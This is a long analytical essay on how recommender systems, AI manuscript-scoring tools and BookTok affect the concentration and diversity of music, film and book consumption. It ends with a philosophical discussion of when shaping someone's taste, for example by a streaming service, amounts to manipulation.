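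Now suppose that the smaller group is 20 people who want Javanese gamelan music. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, the software would label 19 of them as gamelan listeners along with 49 people who aren't, so it would still recommend pop to everyone. Improvements in accuracy therefore help works with a moderate following before they help obscure ones. In practice, obscure works are at a further disadvantage because few people have played them, which leaves the software little data to learn from.

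Errors don't always favour the majority. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, proves that a system doing its best for users may recommend a minority's favourite to as few as nobody or as many as twice the number of people who want it, depending on the kind of error. Haupt also states that if errors are equally likely for both groups, the minority's share can only fall. The jazz example contradicts this, because at 95 per cent accuracy 140 people get jazz and only 100 want it.

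The Netflix experiment compares two versions of a personalised recommender, so it can't show whether viewing is more or less concentrated than it would be with no recommender. Two decades of personalisation may already have changed how popular Netflix's biggest hits were, and any such change affected both groups equally. The result also may not apply to music, because Netflix's buyers choose a catalogue of several thousand titles, whereas Spotify carries more than 100 million tracks. All six researchers worked for Netflix, but the experiment's size and random assignment make the basic result hard to doubt.

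### The diversity paradox in simulations

Fleder and Hosanagar described a pattern that researchers sometimes call the diversity paradox, in which individual consumption becomes more varied while total consumption becomes less so. The online shop simulated in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* mostly showed this pattern. Much the same team has since revised its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated two years of shopping, based on Amazon purchases, and two years of listening, based on records from the music site Last.fm. They tried eight recommenders and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always.

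The more often simulated listeners followed recommendations, the more varied their histories were at the end of the two years, and the same was true of many of the shoppers. But when Barlacchi and colleagues tracked people month by month, they found that the variety in each person's consumption fell throughout. They conclude that the apparent gain is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

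That conclusion goes too far. Variety fell at every simulated rate of following recommendations, including zero, and recommendations can't explain the fall among people who never followed them. A likelier cause is how the simulated people choose for themselves, since 40 per cent of the options they consider come from what they have consumed before and another 40 per cent from what is generally popular.

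The measure of variety is also odd, because it depends only on how evenly someone spreads her plays over the artists she has played, not on how many artists there are. A listener who plays two artists ten times each gets a perfect score, while one who plays fifty artists but has a few favourites gets a lower score.

The results for total consumption are more informative because they differ so much between the two settings. Barlacchi and colleagues measured inequality on a scale where 0 means that all items sell equally and values near 1 mean that a few items account for nearly all sales. In the shop, one recommender raised inequality from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. When people took four-fifths of their choices from that recommender instead of one-fifth, coffee sales were 36 per cent higher and sales of electrical outlets were 86 per cent lower. The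 changes were much smaller on the music site. The top artists gained plays there mainly because their existing listeners played them more often, and one simple recommender drew new listeners to obscure artists.

### Australian artists and French listeners

Musicians in smaller countries worry that recommenders steer local listeners towards foreign music. Will Page, formerly Spotify's chief economist, reported in 2025 that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia had fallen by 30 per cent between 2021 and 2024. He blamed algorithms that match music to listeners by language but not by geography, so that Australians get English-language music from anywhere.

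Malik and Morrow (2026), in *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, found no evidence that AI was killing Australian music in data on 2.27 million tracks, 12,333 artists and 5,000 Spotify playlists from seven English-speaking countries. But playlists compiled by software drew on only a quarter as many different tracks as those compiled by editors, and in every country they closely resembled the American ones. These playlists also favoured established artists, who made 77 per cent of the American tracks in the sample and 22 per cent of the Australian ones.

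These figures describe what is on the playlists, but they don't measure how much people listen to those tracks, and some playlists have millions of followers while others have almost none. A loss of local music also doesn't necessarily mean more concentration. If Australians stopped playing ten local bands and took up a hundred American ones, their listening would be less Australian but also less concentrated. Page's 30 per cent fall is a loss to Australian musicians whichever way concentration moved, but a fall over three years doesn't by itself show what caused it.

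People also differ in how far they let a service choose for them. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, studied a year of listening by 8,639 paying subscribers to Deezer in France, about 51 million plays in all. They sorted them into four groups:

- 62 per cent chose nearly everything themselves, typically 94 per cent of their plays.
- 19 per cent chose about 70 per cent themselves and left most of the rest to algorithms.
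- 11 per cent relied mainly on algorithms, typically for 58 per cent of their plays.
- 8 per cent made heavy use of editors' playlists, typically for 38 per cent of their plays.

These groups have no sharp boundaries, and the researchers treat them much as an economist treats income brackets. To measure repetition, they divided the number of different songs a person played by her total number of plays, so someone whose 100 plays include 60 different songs scores 0.6. Among people who listened equally often, those who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most. Algorithms and editors sometimes had opposite effects on listeners, depending on the group. Listeners who favoured editors' selections concentrated more on successful artists, according to *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?* (Koppe, 2021), an article for the French research organisation CNRS.

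Villermet and colleagues compared music streaming with the playlists of 39 French radio stations. Radio was usually more repetitive than people's own listening, but it often played more songs by less popular artists. So a person whose streaming is more varied than the radio may still be hearing mostly popular artists.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study compared and measured.

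| Study | Compared with | One person's variety | Consumption as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, online retailer | No recommender | Same or higher | More concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | Podcasts popular with similar people | Fewer categories | Listeners less alike |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | An older version of the recommender | Slightly more titles | Slightly less concentrated |
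| Anderson and colleagues, Spotify | Music people found themselves | Songs more alike | Not measured |
| Villermet and colleagues, Deezer | People who choose nearly everything themselves | Fewer repeats | Varies with the type of listener |

Whether a study finds that recommendations concentrate attention probably depends most on what it compares them with. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, point out that researchers can compare recommendations with no recommendation, an alphabetical list, a popularity ranking or a human editor's choice. Holtz and colleagues compared personal recommendations with lists of ten popular podcasts, which were the same for everyone in an age group. Almost any personalisation will make people less alike than such a list would. A retailer that adds a recommender to a shop that had none may instead draw attention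 to bestsellers that many customers would have overlooked.

Spotify and Deezer seem to disagree because they measure listening differently. Someone who spends a week alternating between one funk song and one Gregorian chant is very repetitive by the Deezer measure but has unusually broad taste by the Spotify one. People who choose their own music may well return often to favourites that have little in common. Similarly, a podcast listener who goes from one true-crime series to five has tried more titles without adding a category.

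The effect depends on the platform because recommenders need data. Netflix has a small catalogue and an enormous number of viewers, so it can learn who would enjoy a moderately popular film. A shop with many products and few purchases per customer has less data to learn from and should rely more on bestsellers. If this is right, crude recommenders tend to concentrate attention and better ones do so less, but obscure works gain little from either. This fits the experiments fairly well, though none of them compares a modern streaming service's recommender with having no recommender.

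### Whether creators follow the rankings

Recommendations could have a larger effect on culture if they changed what people make, but the evidence for this is thin. The clearest cases are the duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks that Spotify tries to detect, which are evidently crude attempts to exploit how the service counts and recommends music. Ordinary songwriters may adapt too. One of the Italian sociologists' interviewees said they do, and described choruses moving to the start of songs.

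Songs did change in roughly that way, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The music researcher Hubert Léveillé Gauvin found that the average introduction to an American top-ten hit shrank from more than 20 seconds in the mid-1980s to about 5 in 2015. Spotify only reached the United States in 2011, so much of that period came before streaming. Radio programmers and impatient listeners may have been pushing songwriters towards shorter introductions long before anyone measured skip rates.

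Mary Benner and Joel Waldfogel reported in 2023 that producers could sustain a business in medium-budget films. Aridor and colleagues connect this to their finding that better recommendations help moderately popular titles. The two findings are consistent, but cheaper production and the studios' need to fill new streaming services would also encourage medium-budget films.

Experiments like the one at Netflix can't settle this, however large they are. They give viewers different recommendations, but all the viewers choose from the same catalogue. If producers respond to a change in the recommender, both groups see the new films. Researchers would need to vary how the recommender treats different creators. A platform could, for example, stop penalising skips in the first thirty seconds for a random selection of musicians, tell those musicians, and check a year or two later whether their introductions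 had grown longer.

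## Who decides which books are worth reading?

Most songs and films now reach people through a few services that both supply and recommend them. But an agent, an editor, a critic, a bookseller, a prize jury and a reader posting from a phone may all still judge the same novel. Software now has some part in many of those judgements, sometimes making the decision in place of a person and sometimes only giving people more information.

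### The slush pile

Most first-time novelists send a finished manuscript to agents, who decide whether it could succeed. Agents help revise the promising manuscripts before offering them to editors. Two agents told the New Statesman (2026) that they were getting more submissions written by AI. Publishers call their unsolicited manuscripts the slush pile, and several companies now sell software to sort it.

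Manuscript AI, from the publishing software company Trilogy, scores a manuscript's sales potential from 0 to 100. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trilogy Launches AI-Powered Manuscript Assessment Tool for Publishers*, it does this by comparing the text with the sales of bestsellers in its genre over the past twenty years. It also predicts the star rating that readers would give. Both scores deserve some suspicion. Studying only bestsellers can't show what makes a book sell, because many thrillers that failed also had short chapters and a troubled detective. And if success is as unpredictable for books as it was for the songs in Salganik and colleagues' experiment, neither software nor a human reader could predict sales very well from the text.

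Trilogy offers the tool as help for editors and agents. But if a publisher receives 2,000 manuscripts and an editor reads only the 100 with the highest scores, the software has in effect rejected the other 1,900, even though the editor still chooses what to publish. For the tool to do no more than inform the editor, somebody must also read the manuscripts with low scores.

Angry Robot, a science-fiction and fantasy imprint that accepts manuscripts without an agent, planned to sort submissions with a program named Storywise but dropped the plan after writers objected. Moher reported that its publisher, Eleanor Teasdale, had hoped to answer authors much faster. Teasdale said the system would have flagged suspected AI manuscripts for a person to consider in full. When another company showed similar software at the Frankfurt Book Fair, agents said they would be wary of relying on machines to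 recognise talent, according to The Bookseller's *Agents wary after MyPoolitzer launches AI-assisted submissions software at Frankfurt*. In *AI & the Slush Pile*, Friedman reported many experiments but no implementation yet.

Some publishers may use such tools without announcing it, and researchers have hardly studied how agents and acquiring editors use AI. Prize juries are even harder to assess because no good public evidence shows whether any use software to draw up a longlist or choose a winner.

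Publishers are more open about rejecting AI writing. Duotrope's *AI Policy* figures for September 2026 show that 91 per cent of publishers with a known policy refused AI work altogether, although the policy of 63 per cent of all those listed was unknown. Enforcing such a rule may depend on software. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in 2026 after considering an independent analysis that judged it to be largely AI-generated.

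### Books that skip the editor

Authors can avoid agents and editors by publishing through Amazon, which lists almost any book at next to no cost. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly e-book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI-generated text. The May version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reports a rise from roughly 100,000 to over 300,000 books a month. Reimers and Waldfogel identified AI text by running 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through a commercial detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how readers voice that suspicion in reviews, cautions that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

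After adjusting for category and month of release, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books had about 61 per cent fewer ratings than human ones, and ratings track sales closely. Most of the gap arose because inexperienced and less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained.

The average new book attracted fewer readers, but more books were modestly successful. In categories where releases grew fastest, the top 200 new books each month did no better than before, while books ranked below 600 did considerably better than books at those ranks used to. Readers benefited only modestly from these changes. The May version's measure is "quality", defined as whatever gets people to buy a book. The current title uses the more accurate word "usage" instead.

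Chakrabarty and colleagues examined the full texts of 14,419 self-published novels released from January 2023 to March 2026 and matched them to daily Amazon sales.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to a quarter of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

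None of these books carried a notice saying whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content to the company but does not tell customers, whereas Spotify puts a badge on AI Personas. By the spring of 2026, books in which AI wrote more than a quarter of the text made up about a fifth of sales in the sample, and the one that earned the most had sold about 80,000 copies. One author reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 names and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 per book.

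Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books dilute the market by taking money and attention from other authors. They report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. The sample excludes books published before 2023, which weakens this comparison. The first quarter contains only new books, while later quarters also include older ones that sell a few copies each.

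Reimers and Waldfogel's comparison of each book's first 90 days is fairer. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres, even among books with no AI text. It rose by 35 per cent in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where AI use began last and was lowest. This fits the dilution argument, though a similar surge in human-written novels might have had the same effect. They also found that established authors were not publishing fewer books, so the harm so far is probably to authors' earnings per book rather than to how much they write.

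On Amazon, software has partly taken over the editor's job of rejecting books, because search results and recommendations help determine which of 300,000 new books a month readers notice.

### Bookshops, websites and chatbots

Physical bookshops have more influence in Germany than Amazon's size might suggest. In 2024 they took 41 per cent of the book trade's turnover and online sales took 25 per cent, according to the Börsenverein's *The German book market remains resilient in challenging times*. About half of those online sales went through the websites of physical bookshops.

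*Tales of Tails* (Lüke, 2024) compares weekly German sales of about 50,000 top-selling titles across online shops, chain stores and independent bookshops from 2011 to 2018. Sales were heavily concentrated on a few bestsellers both online and offline. Niche titles accounted for a negligible share, though the data may understate it because they cover only top sellers. Moderately popular books were more prominent online and in independent bookshops than in chain stores, which concentrated more on bestsellers. Moderately popular titles also gained in the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues.

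German law fixes book prices, so online discounts can't explain the difference. Recommendations might explain it, but so might a website's unlimited shelf space or its customers' tastes. Independent bookshops, where booksellers chose the stock, sold a more diverse range of older titles than the chains did, which makes it harder to credit the software.

When a bookshop closes, some of its customers don't move online. Götz, Herold and colleagues attribute 26 to 55 per cent of the fall in German book sales between 2014 and 2017 to the declining number of bookshops (*The substitutability between brick-and-mortar stores and e-Commerce*). They suggest that some people value a shop's advice, displays and atmosphere. If so, online recommenders did not fully replace the bookseller for those customers.

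A chatbot might make better recommendations, since a reader can describe her mood and the last three novels she gave up on. It could also favour acclaimed books, as language models favoured acclaimed films in a forced choice. But there are no good public figures on how many people buy a book because a chatbot suggested it, or on which books benefit.

In *If You Liked That, You Will Love This*, the Denmark-based media scholar Susana Tosca (2023) explored the older kind of recommendation by following Amazon's links from *Don Quixote*, imitating her childhood habit of wandering along library shelves. The first page led to *Crime and Punishment*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and other classics. *Crime and Punishment* then led to *War and Peace* and *The Trial*, but also to Austen, Joyce and Sherlock Holmes. Tosca found that the links kept leading her towards English literature.

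The list comes from one person's browsing, and her purchase history may have influenced it, but it looks much like a syllabus. Amazon bases many of these links on what customers buy or view together, and students buy what their teachers assign. Its recommendations can therefore reflect the judgements of schools and critics, even without any definition of a classic in the software.

### Stars and critics

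*Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2021) compared the influence of newspaper reviews and Amazon star ratings on book sales. Popular books attract both, so a simple correlation with sales would be misleading. The researchers measured the effect of reviews by looking for a jump in a book's daily sales when the review appeared. For ratings, they checked whether a book's sales varied with its rating across Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites, where the same book can have different stars. They followed 10,641 titles through 2018.

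A review in the *New York Times* raised a book's sales by 55 per cent over the next five days, and by about 80 per cent if the paper also recommended it. Over the year, the gain was only 2.8 per cent. Ratings had a steadier effect, with sales rising by about 0.63 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in a book's star rating, so a book that went from 4.0 to 4.4 stars would sell roughly 6 per cent more.

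For an individual book, a professional review mattered about twice as much as the star rating. But 91 per cent of the titles had a star rating by the end of the year, while newspapers review only a few per cent of new books. Across the market, star ratings were worth $35.8 million to American consumers and professional reviews $3.2 million. Nearly all of that value came from people choosing better books rather than buying more of them.

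Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that Amazon's star ratings had displaced critics. The effect of a *New York Times* review did not weaken between 2004 and 2018, and the star ratings mostly covered books that no newspaper would have reviewed. Readers supply the ratings, and Amazon's software weighs them by factors such as how recent they are and whether the reader bought the book. The resulting score informs shoppers' choices.

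The dollar figures measure how well people choose among books given what they already enjoy. A critic who persuades readers to keep reading a difficult novel may change what they enjoy, and the figures don't measure that change. The data also predate BookTok, the part of TikTok where people recommend books to one another.

### BookTok

On BookTok, people recommend books in videos, and TikTok's software determines who sees them. The research firm Circana tied about 59 million American print sales in 2024 to BookTok, according to Publishers Weekly's *TikTok Uncertainty Prompts the Book Business to Envision an Even Better Future* (2025). That is about 7.5 per cent of the year's total of 782 million print books, as given in InsideHook's *TikTok Shop Wants to Be Your New Favorite Bookstore*. In Germany, BookTok-linked sales reached 28 million books and €482 million in 2025, up from 12 million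 books in 2023, according to Media Control's *#BookTok community helps sell more than 50 million books across Europe* (2026).

These figures cover sales of books associated with BookTok, whether or not BookTok caused the sales. Media Control, which compiles TikTok's bestseller list, counts books that appear on the list or whose sales rose markedly during a viral trend. If a novel sells 100,000 copies and TikTok videos prompted 20,000 of those purchases, this method could count all 100,000. The list has also expanded to 17 genres, which could raise the total even if TikTok's influence stayed the same. Other causes also contribute to these sales. D'Amore-McKim School of Business' *How TikTok Made Reading Fun Again* notes that a film caused a surge in sales of *Where the Crawdads Sing*, and that a new book by Madeline Miller may have revived interest in *The Song of Achilles*.

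Total German book sales suggest that many of these purchases replaced others. The trade's turnover fell from €9.88 billion to €9.62 billion in 2025, and people in their twenties bought 17.8 per cent fewer books, according to the Börsenverein. Sales to 16- to 19-year-olds rose by 7.7 per cent, so BookTok may have got some teenagers to read more. People in their twenties might also have bought even fewer books without it.

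The effect is clearest for old books with no other reason to sell. A very small press had to print many more copies of *Cain's Jawbone*, a murder puzzle from the 1930s, after one person posted a video about it. Penguin's cheap edition of Dostoevsky's *White Nights* sold over 54,000 copies in 2024 after BookTok users took it up, according to Pursuit's *The viral publishing sensation that may be BookTok's last*. TikTok could measure the average effect by boosting videos about randomly chosen books and comparing those books' sales with sales of similar books it didn't boost.

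Shops and publishers have adapted to BookTok. Barnes & Noble sets out BookTok tables, and German bookshops put official BookTok stickers on covers. Editors increasingly find authors online or favour writers with many followers, according to The Week's *BookTok is reviving publishing*. The literary agent Victoria Marini told Axios (*How BookTok is reshaping Hollywood*, 2026) that BookTok gives film studios real-time consumer data, unlike bestseller lists, which editors curate. In these cases, an editor or producer draws on the feed but can still turn down a book or author.

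There is little good evidence on how far BookTok changes what publishers buy. *Del crític al prosumidor*, a Spanish student thesis from 2026, draws on interviews with two BookTokers and with marketing staff at Grupo Planeta and Penguin Random House in Spain. It concludes that BookTok is pushing publishers' lists towards romantasy, a blend of romance and fantasy, and towards a few viral plot devices, and that publishers now translate and produce books faster to catch a trend. But marketing staff are less well placed to say which manuscripts editors declined than which books they promote. A count of the books publishers acquired in each genre before and after BookTok would be better evidence.

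### Sales and standing

Critics mostly review different books from the ones the public buys. Only 9.3 per cent of the books that major American newspapers reviewed in 2018 appeared on *USA Today*'s weekly list of the top 150 sellers. The figures imply that roughly nine in ten of that year's bestselling titles were not reviewed in those newspapers during the year, although critics had reviewed some of them in earlier years.

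This overlap can't show whether heavily recommended books later gain standing, and no good data exist on that. As with playlisted musicians, researchers would need to take books that sold equally well with and without BookTok and compare their later recognition, including their places on university reading lists. In the best-known examples, the books' standing was secure before BookTok recommended them. Critics had admired *White Nights* long before TikTok existed and its videos brought readers to the book.

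*Bestsellerlisten in Theorie und Empirie* (Schaffrick 2024) distinguishes bestseller lists, which make popular books more popular by announcing their popularity, from prizes, which can draw attention to books that few people have read. TikTok's bestseller list and stickers fall into the first category, but in 2023 TikTok also held book awards in Britain and Ireland, where users voted for their favourite classic, among other things. Unlike recommendations in a personalised feed, awards and stickers are public marks that everyone in a bookshop can see. Whether they consecrate a book depends on whether critics, juries and teachers come to respect them.

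### New readers and familiar plots

Newspapers would never have reviewed most romance or fantasy novels. The *New York Times* reportedly reviews about 1 per cent of the books it receives. Steiner describes the alarm over BookTok as a familiar moral panic about popular genres, and especially about what young women read. Post45's *Reading with Algorithms* points out that BookTok has launched new writers and found larger audiences for authors who had sold only moderately. A study summarised by Editing Research found that most BookTok videos feature white and heterosexual characters and creators, but that there are also large pockets of more diverse voices and stories.

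One objection to feeds is that they favour books people can describe in a phrase. A viewer who comes across "enemies to lovers" knows in two seconds what kind of pleasure to expect, while a novel whose appeal lies in its sentences or its slow change of mood needs a longer explanation. A program that scores manuscripts against past bestsellers would probably add to this bias, because a book unlike any before it would have no bestseller to match.

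Publishers followed fashions long before TikTok, and editors also make a novel easy to classify when they pitch it as a cross between two recent hits. BookTok seems to have brought attention to genres that critics neglected, but within those genres it may reward the books that are easiest to label. Researchers could check the second claim by comparing novels in the same genre that received similar ratings from people who finished them. If the ones with familiar plot devices reached many more readers through TikTok than through bookshops, the feed would be favouring them because they are easy to describe.

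## When is it wrong to shape someone's taste?

A feed that steers readers towards "enemies to lovers" romances may change what they enjoy, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. Parents sing to their babies, teachers set novels that most of the class would never have opened, and critics write hoping to change people's minds. Someone nobody had influenced would have hardly any taste. Brown similarly argues that people choose careers, neighbourhoods and partners partly on other people's recommendations, and become who they are partly through those choices.

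If influencing taste were wrong in itself, most education would be wrong too. But parents and teachers can also shape taste badly, so the comparison with education doesn't show that recommenders do nothing wrong. For example, a father wrongs his son if he mocks him for liking ballet until the boy gives it up. It is difficult to say what distinguishes this father from parents and teachers who shape taste acceptably.

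### Two sisters and jazz

Suppose Ruth has never cared for jazz. She starts listening to a late-night jazz show on the radio, and within a year she loves the music. Her sister Clare comes to love the same records because a streaming service kept adding jazz after her usual music. If the service wronged Clare but the show's presenter did not wrong Ruth, some difference between the service and the presenter should explain why.

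The intention to change someone's taste can't be what makes shaping it wrong. The presenter wanted to win people over to jazz and said so on air, while the service's software had only found that jazz kept people like Clare listening. An intention to exploit people can make it wrong, but a company can't excuse itself just by showing that it had no such intention. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper on what AI systems should aim at when people's wants change, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) deliberately define incentives for influence to include accidental influence. On their definition, even a system rewarded only for acting at random has an incentive to influence people if its random actions happen to change them. A company that learns of such an effect and carries on has chosen to let it continue.

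Concealment looks more promising as a test of when influence is wrong. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. Brown repeats their example of a leaked Facebook strategy document, which described how the company could work out when young people felt "stressed" or "useless", information that would help advertisers time their ads. If a record label had secretly paid the presenter to play its records, Ruth could reasonably feel wronged even though she loves them. But a friend who plays Billie Holiday at dinner, hoping to convert a guest without saying so, has done no harm. Openness doesn't always help, either. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that someone can manipulate people who know exactly how the manipulation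 works. Concealment matters mainly when it stops people from resisting influence they would otherwise have resisted.

The radio station sells advertising and the presenter wants to keep his job, so self-interest doesn't separate him from the service either. The more important difference is how each acts when its interests conflict with the listener's. Suppose an hour of jazz in the evening makes Clare happy, while two more hours leave her short of sleep and earn the service more money. The radio show ends at midnight even if advertisers would like it to run longer, but a service that maximises listening time keeps playing.

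The presenter also gives reasons. He tells Ruth to follow the bass under the solo, and she can try that on records he never plays, or decide that he is wrong. Brown says that telling a partner "You should take it" about a job offer is some help, but adding that she would make a good manager, or that the job would halve her commute, is more useful because she can then judge how much those things matter to her. Clare gets no reasons, but neither do listeners to an all-night jazz station without a presenter, and nobody accuses the station of wronging them.

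The service would have treated Clare exactly the same way if she were its only customer, so its size can't be what wrongs her. But size does matter for listeners as a whole. A presenter with odd ideas about jazz misleads one town, and other towns have other presenters. A service with hundreds of millions of users can repeat the same mistake everywhere and leave few people with different habits who might notice it.

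Clare can close the app just as Ruth can switch off the radio, but many people find closing an app harder. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Though they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. People had evidently been using their phones more than they wanted to, but they could cut down once they had a tool that worked.

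White (2024) argues in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* that critics exaggerate how much control platforms have. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44 per cent of them drew a click, and now fewer than 1 per cent do. In 2009, about 8 per cent of internet users accounted for 85 per cent of clicks on advertisements. This evidence doesn't apply well to Clare, because an advertisement is easier to ignore than the next song in a queue. But difficulty of exit can't be all that makes it wrong to shape someone's taste. Small children can't escape their parents' record collection, and we don't usually think their parents wrong them by playing it. So parents owe a child more care than a presenter owes an adult who can switch off, and a service that is hard to leave also owes its users more care.

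So none of the six differences makes influence wrong in every case, although a secret payment or a feed that profits from keeping Clare awake comes close. White worries that people will remain able to look elsewhere but gradually stop wanting to. If that happened to Clare, being able to leave easily would not help her much.

### When a number takes over

White builds on the work of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) says value capture happens when people whose values are rich or still forming encounter a simple version of those values, often a number supplied by an institution, and adopt it unaltered, and it comes to dominate their decisions.

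One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long-awaited European holiday with two friends who refused to go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbits. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps were more important than art. People may even describe their values as they did before while using a number to apply them. For example, a reader who set herself a target of a hundred books a year might start choosing short ones and still say she read for love of literature. If she sometimes asked whether the target was helping her enjoy books, and dropped it when it wasn't, she would be using the number without being captured by it.

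Nguyen doesn't object to getting values from other people. A friend taught him to hear the thrill of live improvisation in jazz, and he then worked out for himself what moved him in it. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued exactly the same things she did.

Nguyen accepts the objection that many people choose to be captured, as when they buy a Fitbit because they know it will get them walking. But he compares this to clicking "agree" on a software licence, where the only choice is to take the whole package or leave it. He no longer rests his case on autonomy, because he found that his earlier argument did not hold up against feminist work on how much even autonomous people owe to others. He now appeals to results, arguing that people who adjust their values in the light of experience tend to end up with values that suit them. For example, he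 was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rock faces, as the sport's grading system encourages, but became happy when he began looking for elegant climbs instead.

Nguyen thinks choosing better numbers would not help much, because large organisations need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. This made it more informative than an acre, but only people who knew the place could say how big it was, and distant officials preferred acres. A charity running a music service would face the same pressure to use uniform measures, even if it had no wish to exploit anyone. Nguyen thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks for vaccination or climate change, but sees much less to gain from everyone pursuing the same definition of good music.

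White points out that Nguyen offers little evidence for the further claim that captured people stop noticing what the number doesn't measure. White cites experiments to support it, in which people first earned money for spotting a certain colour. Later, when the colour no longer mattered, it still slowed their search for something else. White admits that these experiments are very different from life online.

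Nguyen's account also fits musicians better than listeners. A songwriter sees her stream count every day and may start writing songs to raise it, but Clare never sees the score that put a song in her queue. The service's own staff may be most at risk of value capture, if they set out to help listeners find music they love and end up caring about minutes played instead.

### Sour grapes

A listener's taste can narrow without her seeing any number. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the fox's preference adaptive because it had shifted to fit what was available, through a process the fox neither controlled nor noticed. He contrasted this with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. He used the idea against utilitarians,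 who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a lack of options produced those wants, satisfying them does little to show that the arrangement is good.

Suppose Clare's service stops offering tracks longer than five minutes because people skip them, and a year later she says that long pieces bore her. Her contentment would be poor evidence that the service had served her well. Elster thought we could distinguish learning from adaptation, because someone who has tried both options and learned which she prefers doesn't change her mind each time one disappears. If Clare began to enjoy long pieces as soon as they returned to her queue, her boredom was probably sour grapes, an adaptation to their absence.

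This can apply even when a service has over 100 million tracks and lets Clare search for any long piece she likes. She can only search for music she has heard of, so a recording that nobody ever mentions to her might as well be missing from the catalogue.

A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who defends many adaptive preferences. People come to love the town they grew up in or the only job they could get, and it would be strange to tell them their love doesn't count. Bruckner would ask whether they stand by the preference when they reflect on it. This seems a better test than asking where the preference came from, since every taste has some history of limited options. The test also excuses the service less than it might appear to, because Clare can't reflect on an influence she doesn't know about.

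### Standing by what one likes

Brown's account of authenticity develops this idea of reflection, starting from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (what people want) and second-order desires (what they want to want). A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and wishes she had the courage to paint, acts every day on a desire she does not want to have. Brown treats both self-understanding and a match between the two levels of desire as parts of authenticity, and finds that recommenders tend to damage the match but can help with self-understanding.

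Recommenders damage the first because they learn from behaviour. Suppose someone skips one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. She may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, or hate this one but be unable to look away, or someone may have started talking to her. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders work against second-order desires by design. That is a little too strong, since an uninformative signal would produce errors in all directions. The bias comes from giving more weight to viewing time, which people rarely think about, than to choices they have considered.

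On the second part, Brown tells the story of Ellie House, a BBC journalist. Before she realised that she was bisexual, Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself in this way. Recommenders generalise from people who behave alike, and in Doyle's view someone who relies on such generalisations is no longer making up her own mind. She is like a person who believes she is angry because a wristband that analyses her voice indicates that she is. Brown replies that House did not defer to the software, because the recommendations raised a question that she answered herself. Doyle restricts the objection to people who defer without thinking, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

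Brown is more worried about people who guess wrongly why they are shown certain content. In an invented case, Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. The software is responding to her neighbourhood, but she decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives.

*Inauthentic Value Shifts* recounts a dispute over whether authenticity deserves separate attention. The paper's own side had argued that anyone designing an AI system should consider the risk that people become alienated from their own identity. It was especially concerned about people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, because language models tend to reflect the values of those societies. Aboodi (2025) objected that an inauthentic change in values is a problem only when manipulation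 causes it, and that the worry about inauthenticity is peculiar to those same societies. The first objection has some force, because if Clare's taste changed openly and she is glad of it, it is hard to say what she has lost.

Ashton and Franklin rely on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, so they would ask what Clare wanted her taste to become. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes she didn't. People also commonly wish they liked something they dislike, as one of the two does with mushrooms. People care how their preferences change too, and most would rather learn to like something than have somebody trick them into it. On this view, the service did Clare a favour if she had always wished she understood jazz, but not if she had hoped to spend her evenings practising the piano.

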